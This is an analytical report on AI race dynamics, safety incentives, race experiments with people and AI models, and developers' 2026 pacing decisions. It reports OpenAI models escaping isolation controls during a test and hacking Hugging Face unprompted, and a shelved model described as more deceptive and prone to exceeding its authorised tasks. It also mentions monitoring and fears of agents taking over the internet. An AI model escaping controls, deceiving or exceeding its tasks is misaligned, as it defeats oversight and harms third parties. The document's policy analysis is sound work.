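- If it is worth a lot, the supplier charges a low fee and publishes more, though not everything, because early use ties the customer to its model.

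Forcing the supplier to be fully open can therefore backfire. A supplier that will lose the customer anyway has no reason to offer a low fee at the start. In one numerical example from Xu and colleagues, where experience is worth a lot, the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5. The application firm at first puts 39 percent less effort into adapting the model, but later puts in 9 percent more than it otherwise would have, because the rival's model is easier to adapt. Society loses if the early harm is greater than the later benefit.

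The key assumption is that experience with one AI model is useless with another. If enough of it carries over, the problem can disappear. The formal model leaves out safety, but adapting an AI model includes checking how it behaves, so a higher fee could mean less testing. The formal model also leaves out the harm that criminals might do with open weights.

### Safety that customers do not pay for

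Customers notice when a chatbot invents a refund policy or insults them, and they may pay more for one that doesn't. But safety features do not always win customers, even when the benefit is easy to see. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* recalls that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no advantage over Chevrolet. Three years later, Volvo gave away its design for the three-point belt and became famous for safety.

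Gertz and Kilcrease (2026), in *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, expect businesses and governments to be more cautious buyers than consumers, who often can't judge the risks and don't bear all of them. Gertz and Kilcrease worry most about transparency when a developer uses a model internally, because no customer is there to ask questions.

But a seat belt protects the person who buys the car, whereas research that prevents an AI catastrophe protects everyone, including people who buy from a less careful developer. Suppose such research would cost a supplier 6 and spare the world an expected loss of 1,000, of which the application firms would have borne 0.1. A supplier that gets 40 percent of its customers' benefit would earn 0.04. The supplier therefore has almost no commercial reason to do the research, even though the benefit to the world is 100 times as large as in the earlier example.

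Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. Laufer and colleagues combine all kinds of harm into one number, but they assume that revenue rises with safety, so their results apply only to safety that customers pay for. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) comes closer to covering safety that customers don't pay for. In its model, companies that use AI pay the full cost of checking its work, while most of the benefit goes to others. If the law doesn't hold them responsible for any of the wider harm, they stop checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise warns that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace.

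Making companies pay for the harm they cause would help, but only up to what they can afford. A company worth $2 trillion that causes $20 trillion of damage can pay for only a tenth of it, so it has no financial reason to worry about the rest. Lawfare calls this AI's "judgment-proof problem". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recommends compulsory insurance against catastrophes, since insurers would insist on minimum precautions before covering a developer. But insurers can also go bankrupt, and they couldn't pay claims after human extinction.

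The two kinds of safety overlap. A model that breaks into other companies' computers is bad for business and may also be a warning of something worse. A 2026 forum post, *assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, argues that developers have had much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety since the Hugging Face incident, in which an AI hacked a company. It also warns that companies may hide problems instead of solving them, and so produce deceptive models that customers would struggle to tell from safe ones.

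### Whether thin margins would leave less for safety

If competition makes margins as thin as Narayanan and Kapur expect, developers will have little money for research, and safety research that no customer pays for might be the first thing they cut.

This argument is weaker for the safety that customers do pay for. In an extension of Tsoy's model, a rival supplier lowers fees but leaves spending on safety unchanged, provided the original supplier stays in business. If the rival lowers the fee by 3 whether or not the supplier improves its model, an improvement that would have earned the supplier an extra 4 without the rival still earns it an extra 4.

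Spending on research to prevent a catastrophe is more like a donation, because it depends on what a company's owners believe and how much they can spare. Thin margins could therefore reduce it substantially. This worry gets some support from the race model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which firms with few competitors spend part of any extra resources on safety. But high margins don't guarantee that a company will fund this research, since Anthropic spends most of its gross profit on developing the next model.

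Competition can also make delay more expensive. Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, as saying that developers recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up. Each week of delay shortens that period.

Suppose a model cost $1 billion to train and earns an extra $100 million a week while it is ahead. If the lead lasts 12 weeks, the developer earns an extra $1.2 billion. Four more weeks of safety testing would reduce this to $800 million, less than the training cost. If the lead lasts a year, the same testing would still cost $400 million, but the developer would keep $4.8 billion, well above the training cost.

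The effect is different if competition reduces the extra revenue instead of shortening the lead. At $10 million a week, four weeks of testing would cost only $40 million, but even a year's lead would not pay for a $1 billion model. Developers would presumably train cheaper models or release them less often. Thin margins could therefore both shrink the budget for safety research and slow the race.

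Profits are unlikely to pay for enough of this research in either case. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each American, more than a year's output per person. In most of his scenarios, that value justifies spending at least 1 percent of national output every year to reduce the risk from AI, even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion a year, more than four times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

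Governments could raise that much, but they have a similar incentive to leave the work to others. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, compares AI with asteroids, which also threaten everyone. She estimates that American spending on asteroid defence implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the benchmark she takes from Jones. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing.

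## Experiments with people and AI models in simulated races

The race models assume that developers work out and choose the option that benefits them most. People may not do this, so Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid volunteers to play a simple AI race. The game has a prize for finishing ahead and no weapons, so it resembles a race to be first more than an arms race.

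### The rules of the game

Two players each run a company that is developing a technology. In every round, both choose at the same time whether to develop it safely or unsafely. A safe move advances a company 1 step, and an unsafe move advances it 1.5 steps. Starting with round five, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last. Races last nine rounds on average, and the players never know when a race will end.

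The player who has gone furthest wins 100 points, or each player gets 50 in a tie. In every round, players also earn 1 point each if both are safe and 2 each if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, that player gets 2.4 and the other gets 0.6.

Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback, which means losing everything they earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The loser keeps the points from each round, however many of their moves were unsafe.

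Here is a race that ends after five rounds:

| Round | A's move | B's move | Points for A and B | Total steps for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 and 2.4 | 1 and 1.5 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 and 2 | 2.5 and 3 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 and 0.6 | 4 and 4 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 and 0.6 | 5.5 and 5 |
| 5 | Safe | Safe | 1 and 1 | 6.5 and 6 |

A wins by half a step and has 108.4 points, including the prize. Three of A's five moves were unsafe, so if the maximum risk is 60 percent, A has a 36 percent chance of losing every point and an expected score of about 69. B keeps 6.6 points whatever happens to A.

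If A had played safe in round four, the race would have ended in a tie. A would have had 57 points and a 24 percent risk, for an expected value of about 43 points. The unsafe move therefore raised A's expected value by about 26 points, almost entirely because of the prize.

### What people chose

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 finished. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 based on their points. The prize of 100 points was worth £2.

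Before collecting data, the two researchers registered two main predictions. They expected players to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's attitudes to risk to affect how often they made unsafe moves, so each player first chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70.

Neither prediction came true. From the second round on, both groups chose the unsafe move about 56 percent of the time, differing by only 0.03 standard deviations. People's choice of gamble did not predict how they raced.

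The researchers later added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which chose the unsafe move 64 percent of the time. This is about a third of a standard deviation more than the other groups, which is usually considered a small effect. But the groups played in different months, and 69 percent of the new group were South African, compared with 23 percent of the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent. The difference is no longer statistically significant in regressions that adjust for nationality and other characteristics.

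The rival's last move seemed to matter more. If it was unsafe, the odds that a player would make an unsafe move were roughly twice as high. A player who would otherwise make an unsafe move half the time would then make one about two thirds of the time. Players who started with an unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe moves later.

Fernández Domingos and Han did not predict these patterns in advance, so the patterns need confirmation. They may have arisen because some pairs were less careful than others throughout. The model the researchers had registered allows for such differences. In that model, a rival's unsafe move raises by only about a third the odds that a player who has just been safe will make an unsafe move next, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance.

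The evidence that falling behind makes players less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe move more often. But in the main regressions, the effect is clear only when both players have just been safe, and only if the regression also accounts for the player's first move. In that case, being a full step behind raises a 50 percent chance of an unsafe move to about 57 percent. After a player has been unsafe, being behind slightly lowers the estimated chance of an unsafe move.

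The effects of a player's position and the rival's behaviour are also hard to separate, because people usually fall behind when their rival has been less safe. An experiment could separate them by giving one player a random head start.

### A simulation of the same game

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of 100 players who each follow one of four strategies. One strategy is always safe, and another is always unsafe. The other two copy the rival's previous move, but one starts safe and the other starts unsafe. Players tend to switch to strategies that earn more, and occasionally switch at random.

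When players reliably copy success, the always-unsafe strategy dominates at a maximum risk of 10 percent. At 60 percent, most players start unsafe and then copy, and at 90 percent most start safe and then copy.

The strategy that wins at 90 percent does well because a player who starts safe against an unsafe rival stays half a step behind for the rest of the race, and so loses the prize but never risks a setback. In a nine-round race, that player earns 16.6 points, while two players who are always unsafe can each expect only 6.8.

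This version of the simulation matches people's behavior poorly. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues report in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) that it predicts unsafe moves 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time at the three levels of risk, while people made them 64, 56 and 56 percent of the time.

The simulation comes close to the human results only when copying is very unreliable. At the best-fitting setting, a player who compares their strategy with one that earns 60 points more switches to it only about 65 percent of the time. This may be realistic, since people make mistakes, but the researchers chose the setting to fit the results, so the match is weak evidence for their explanation. The simulation also cannot explain how players behave when they are behind, because none of its four strategies responds to being behind.

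### How the game differs from AI development

The biggest difference is that a setback in the game hurts only the player who took the risk, so the experiment cannot show whether people would slow down to protect others. This also makes coming second safe, whereas an AI disaster could harm the loser as much as the winner.

The direction of this bias is unclear. Shared danger would give both players a reason to agree on restraint, but each would also suffer only part of the harm from their own unsafe moves.

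The stakes were small too. Someone who would gamble with £2 might be much more careful with a company, or with their own life. Companies also make decisions differently from individuals. An executive who wants to hurry may have to persuade a board, safety staff and regulators, although investors may also push for speed.

The players saw all of their rival's moves after every round, so nobody could hide progress, which should make cooperation easier according to Fudenberg and Koh's model. But they could not talk or sign an agreement, and they could punish a rival only by being unsafe themselves.

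The tendency to copy a rival is probably the result most likely to hold outside these experiments. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that people often copy the other player in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, which have nothing to do with technology. That makes the result more believable, but it also means the effect may not be specific to races.

### AI models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven AI models play the two-player game against copies of themselves. In the first five rounds, the unsafe move made up 17 percent of choices for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and 73 to 83 percent for three of Google's Gemini Flash models. People averaged 56 percent over the same rounds.

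The models' play also varied less than people's. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. People's races covered all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's races all fell into two of them.

Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every round when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and almost never when the maximum risk was high. This pattern suits two identical players. At 10 percent, a pair that is always unsafe can expect 61 points each, slightly more than the 59 for a pair that is always safe. At 60 percent, the unsafe pair can expect only 27 each. The model may have calculated this, but we can't tell from its moves alone.

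A model can also make plausible moves without understanding how they would change the race. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that was not one of the seven. It answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly but only 22 percent of questions about how a move would change the race. Its choices also depended on irrelevant wording. When the moves were labelled P and Q instead of "safe" and "unsafe", changing the story around the game affected its choices only if P meant safe. Larger models probably understand the game better, but the researchers did not give the seven models the same test.

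AI models are poor stand-ins for human subjects. GPT-5.4-nano's average was almost the same as people's, but its rival's previous move only weakly predicted its next one, so a researcher who used it in place of people would miss the main finding. Models could still be a cheap way to test the instructions before people play.

Pham and colleagues also tried races with three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe move 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. The race models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues mostly predict more danger with more competitors. These results are not a good test of that prediction, because adding players also changed the points for each round, and the researchers ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size.

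In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe move 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano's rate of unsafe moves hardly changed with its position.

How the models tend to behave would matter more if companies or governments let AI systems make competitive decisions. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) found systematic differences between models in simulated nuclear crises, and warned that how a real crisis unfolds could depend on which systems each side uses.

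### Changing the prize or the description

Neither racing experiment varied the prize, so neither can show whether people become more careful when being first is worth less. The game's payoffs suggest that they should, because a smaller prize makes an unsafe move less valuable. In the example race, A's unsafe move in round four was worth about 26 points, but it would have been worth less than 3 if the prize had been 10 instead of 100.

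The closest evidence from people comes from experiments on other kinds of contest. Fernández Domingos and Han cite several in which participants often took greater risks when the winner got more of the reward, or when they had little chance of winning. This supports the idea that a smaller prize would slow an AI race, but in those contests faster progress rarely came with a growing risk of disaster.

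The people also all read the same description of the race, which said they were competing for "technological supremacy" and may have encouraged some to hurry. Changing the description greatly affected how AI models played. Pham and colleagues told models how much appetite for risk the executive running their company had, and raising it from the lowest level to the highest increased unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. However, models that played recklessly when told to act as a reckless executive were mostly following instructions.

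GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) tested descriptions of AI competition on the American public. According to GovAI's *Appendix C*, 2,000 people took part. Some read a short article saying the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Others read that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking. A control group read no article.

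Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect. It led to a 27 percent drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The article quoting Hawking contained the same warning about war and an appeal to use AI for everyone's good, but had no clear effect, so it is doubtful that the warning alone changed people's minds. The call to stay ahead of China did not noticeably increase support for military spending.

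The experiment cannot show how the phrase "arms race" affects people, because all participants, including the control group, first read that analysts believed an arms race was beginning. Participants may also have heard the case for staying ahead so often that one more article had no further effect.

The forum post *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a small experiment in which people imagined an AI crisis where advisers unanimously recommended a military strike. Only 38 percent authorised it. Readers of the scenario put the chance of a US–China agreement against using AI to develop biological or chemical weapons at 48 percent, compared with 39 percent in a control group. This does not necessarily mean that they were more in favour of an agreement, since people may think that only a frightening crisis would bring the two countries together.

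Polls suggest that many Americans value a lead over China but would not give up safety for it. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats considered it important for the United States to lead in AI. In April, Change Research asked voters to choose, and a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead (*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Voters might answer differently if China actually moved ahead.

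War games come closer to the decisions that governments face. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants acted as senior members of the US National Security Council and responded to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Another exercise in the series, "Two Moonshots", is about rivalry. In it, China has started a huge AI programme, and an American company asks the US government for support. Participants had to judge whether the technical claims behind the programme and the company's request were true, and they often recommended capital investment.

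This fits the worry that governments will spend more when they hear of a rival's programme, even before they know how far the rival has got. But the company was also asking for help, and participants might have supported it without any news from China. Repeating the exercise with the same request but no Chinese programme would show how much the rivalry added to their support.

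## What companies and governments have done about speed, safety and cooperation

If AI developers are racing for a large prize, we would expect them to release models as fast as they can, cut any testing that delays a release, and refuse to slow down unless their rivals have to. If a lead in models is worth little, they lose little by waiting and should accept delays more readily. We would expect governments in an arms race to reject limits that could leave them weaker relative to their rivals, though they might still agree on ways to avoid accidents.

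In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American developers, both delayed some of their training, which would be surprising if they were simply racing to be first. The American government, however, behaved much as a government in an arms race would.

### Release speed and testing

Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, according to Artificial Analysis. The fourth, Gemini 4 Neon, came out on November 18, one day after OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and nine days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

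Counting releases exaggerates the speed of progress because developers often sell several versions of one design. At least three of Google's four models belonged to the Gemini 4 family. Google first released one of those three, Gemini 4 Carbon, only to selected users.

The best model's rate of improvement is a more informative measure. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, or about four months of progress at the old rate. One model above the trend does not establish a new trend, but it fits Amodei's (2026) claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress has been much faster since about the summer.

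Amodei attributes the acceleration mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If he is right, a company with no rivals would have sped up too, so faster progress alone is weak evidence of a race.

Shortened testing would be better evidence. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models. A tester of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That could explain some of the change, but probably not a fall from months to days.

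Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. One would expect this from a company in a hurry, but managers also ignore warnings in industries where companies aren't racing.

### OpenAI's pause and the model it shelved

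The hacking happened in July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to see what they could do. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not told them to attack it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The attack involved more than 17,000 individual actions over a weekend, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's nonprofit control.

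On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold after that, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason besides the Hugging Face attack: early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy.

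The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that OpenAI expected its new monitoring to add about 20 percent to the computing used by the models it monitored. The system was supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. Altman expected to release new models soon but said the pause would affect more distant releases.

The timing was bad for OpenAI's business. Its revenue grew only 18 percent from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss rose from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11 billion. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that knows it is weak takes more risk because it has little chance of winning otherwise. OpenAI was behind in revenue but took less risk. However, a team's strength in that model depends on its capability, and OpenAI may not have thought it was behind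 in capability.

Some people online suspected that the pause was marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, and Yicai notes that outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference. Legal pressure is a more convincing explanation, because it would give OpenAI reason to be careful whatever its rivals did. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI had made commitments to state attorneys general about this kind of safety decision, and that its nonprofit must answer for how it handled the attack.

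In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. On September 28, the day of the report, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that companies should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

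OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is evidence against the view that competition forces developers to release whatever they have. But an agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. Tsoy's model of suppliers and application firms would predict the same decision, because customers pay for this kind of safety. The delay was also fairly short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on November 17, two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have come out.

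### What developers may do if a rival takes more risk

Developers' safety policies sometimes include an exception for competition. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

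In February 2026, Anthropic made its safety policy depend more on its competitors' progress. TIME reported that the company had dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Under the new policy, it would delay development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

The argument for such exceptions resembles Tan's model, in which waiting gives no protection because the rival deploys an equally unsafe system anyway. Suppose one company's careless release creates a 10 percent risk of disaster, and a second careless release would raise it to 11 percent. The second company can say that its caution would make little difference. But if five more companies reason the same way and each adds one percentage point, the risk reaches 16 percent.

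These clauses are good evidence that developers see themselves as competing on speed, since a company indifferent to its rivals would not need them. They don't show that a developer will use them. OpenAI has promised to announce any change, which should at least let outsiders find out if it uses them.

### The call to pace the frontier

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has not always favoured slowing down. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if companies in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would continue.

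By June, Anthropic was suggesting a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause AI development. It loosely modeled the idea on arms-control agreements covering intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and said a pause would require the leading developers to take part and a credible way to verify that they had. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* said the proposal gave few specifics. In July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter about the pace of AI development.

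Amodei's essay followed on September 12. He gave two reasons for changing course. One was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He thought a more capable group of agents, equally willing to ignore instructions, might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

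He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any serious extent, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

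The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. They check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, and they examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
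3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Other executives answered quickly. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI models, both responded favourably (Karpf, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards but warned against concentrating power over AI in a few hands (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). He also accepted that the shift towards safety would have a downside (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). On September 23 he told the United Nations Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable and called for global standards (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026).

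*Cooperating against Catastrophe* comes closest to predicting this episode. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that prefer racing when the danger is low can prefer pacing when it is higher, but each must be able to see what the other is doing. The attack on Hugging Face presumably made the danger seem higher, and Amodei's first step is much like the monitoring that Fudenberg and Koh suggest, including the choice of METR.

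Supporting an essay requires little of executives, however, and those with no intention of slowing down might have said the same things, particularly since OpenAI's safety record was in the news that month.

### Who would gain from a slowdown

Karpf, who has spent years analysing what technology executives write, thinks that Amodei is sincere but that the proposals all benefit Anthropic. The company was ahead of OpenAI commercially and wanted the government to require testing that it already did. It was also about to sell shares to the public, and Karpf writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay" doing so.

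Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would work without government backing. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, can do their job because the law requires banks to admit them and regulators can impose heavy fines. An evaluator at Anthropic would work beside people who earn far more, and one with the same skills would eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop the fraud there.

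This is a strong objection to relying on voluntary evaluators, because a company can dismiss them at will, which makes them least useful when it has the most to hide. It is less of an objection to having them at all. Even a weak evaluator makes it harder for a company to hide a large training run, and in the race models hidden progress causes agreements to collapse.

Whether pacing favours the leader depends on the rule. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another. If both must wait 60 days before using each new model for research, the leader stays three months ahead. If instead no developer may exceed some level of capability until safety research catches up, the leader reaches the limit first and has to wait there while its rival closes the gap. Amodei has proposed both kinds of rule, so his proposals would not necessarily lock in Anthropic's position. Compliance costs can also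 favour established companies, but the rules he outlined in November would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which can afford the legal costs.

In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) raises an objection based on national competition that is almost the reverse of Karpf's. Leavy argues that America can win either by owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that the plan threatens both. Inspections and release tests rely on the developer being able to withdraw a model if something goes wrong, which is impossible with an open-weight model. Leavy notes that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months, and thinks China already leads in open weights.

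Leavy is right that the plan fits open-weight models badly. But downloads measure popularity, which is closer to success in a contest over adoption than in a race to superintelligence. American companies could still release open-weight versions of less capable models during a slowdown at the frontier. The argument about reaching superintelligence first is stronger if China is only months behind and doesn't slow down too. Amodei answers that America has other ways to hold China back, mainly export controls, and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

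### Anthropic's delay

Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. It proposes five elements for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on capability. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, explains that developers would have to assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Government or licensed testers could block training as well as releases.

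The most unusual part is the speed limit, which would require a developer that has trained a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to improve future models. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. This would give researchers time to study the new model.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself. If it finishes a frontier model on March 1, for instance, it will not use that model for capability research until March 15. It can use the model for safety and security work right away, and the commitment does not restrict capability research with older models.

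Anthropic also took steps that involved more obvious sacrifices. It postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve alignment and protect the model from theft. After moving dozens of technical staff to safety and security, it began moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Amodei calls these steps experiments and has not made them permanent.

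*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a six-week delay is "very substantial". By his account, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks would be half of a three-month lead.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver ought to stop. He had thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50, but now thinks the proposal is more like 85. Häggström supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add between a year and a year and a half.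 Amodei said in September that a delay of about that length would make a great difference.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects more to the strategy. Amodei believes a successful, careful company can start a "race to the top" on safety. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz likes this but points out that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to do the same. Amodei admits that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't in the lead, though less powerfully, so Anthropic could presumably hold back more than it does.

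There is some evidence that companies copy each other's caution. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published hours after the sequel, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for shared safety standards. But OpenAI had paused training before Amodei published anything about pacing, so the copying did not start with Anthropic. The Chinese news site ifeng also points to a footnote in which Amodei credits OpenAI with assessing the risks of internal training and use since the summer. In the racing experiments, people tended to copy a rival's last move, and these companies may have done the same with safe moves. They may also have been reacting separately to the attack on Hugging Face.

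The share sale doesn't explain the November delay well, because Anthropic had already sold the shares. It better explains September's essay, which required less sacrifice and came while investors were deciding what to think of the company. The delay did not seem to frighten investors, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh. If investors thought the first developer to reach some level of AI would take a huge prize, the loss of six weeks should have worried them. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have liked something else in the announcement or expected rivals to slow down too.

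A shortage of chips could also make delay cheaper. If Anthropic can use the same chips to serve customers, postponing a training run saves it from renting more at short notice. The pause in releases is harder to explain this way, since the company earns most of its revenue from recent models. A long pause would be very expensive, so Anthropic's willingness to extend one would be much better evidence of restraint than a six-week delay.

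Many readers didn't believe either company. Ifeng quotes one who thought that Anthropic wanted a federal charter like a bank's and that OpenAI wanted a freeze before it ran out of money, so that neither would have to compete with Google, open-weight models or China. OpenAI's finances make this suspicion understandable. But OpenAI said in September that it would postpone its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu. The delay would be costly for a company desperate for cash, although OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

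### The White House accord and state laws

On September 29, between Amodei's two essays, President Trump brought the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to the White House, where they signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to slow nobody down.

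Nvidia's signature suggests that the accord requires little of its signatories. Parekh writes that Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with Amodei's call for pacing in September, while the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported it. Two weeks later Nvidia signed the accord, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

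Companies racing to be first would sign this sort of agreement, because it doesn't require them to slow down. Companies trying to avoid tougher laws would sign it too, and the accord's vague reference to future "laws or regulations" leaves the threat of such laws in place. The accord may still do some good if outside evaluators become normal, since a later agreement on speed would need them.

Three states have gone further and made some duties compulsory.

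| State | In force | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other two, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

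*State laws on frontier AI*

New York's law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers, a financial news site. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, so the fine alone would hardly deter it. Public reports of incidents could matter more, because customers, courts and rivals can read them.

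None of these duties limits how fast a company may develop AI, but they may affect the race indirectly. If a developer has to reveal within 72 hours that its model escaped a test, its competitors learn that the danger is real and roughly how capable the model is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that information helps firms keep an agreement to pace development. But it could also give a developer that is about to lose the race a reason to hurry.

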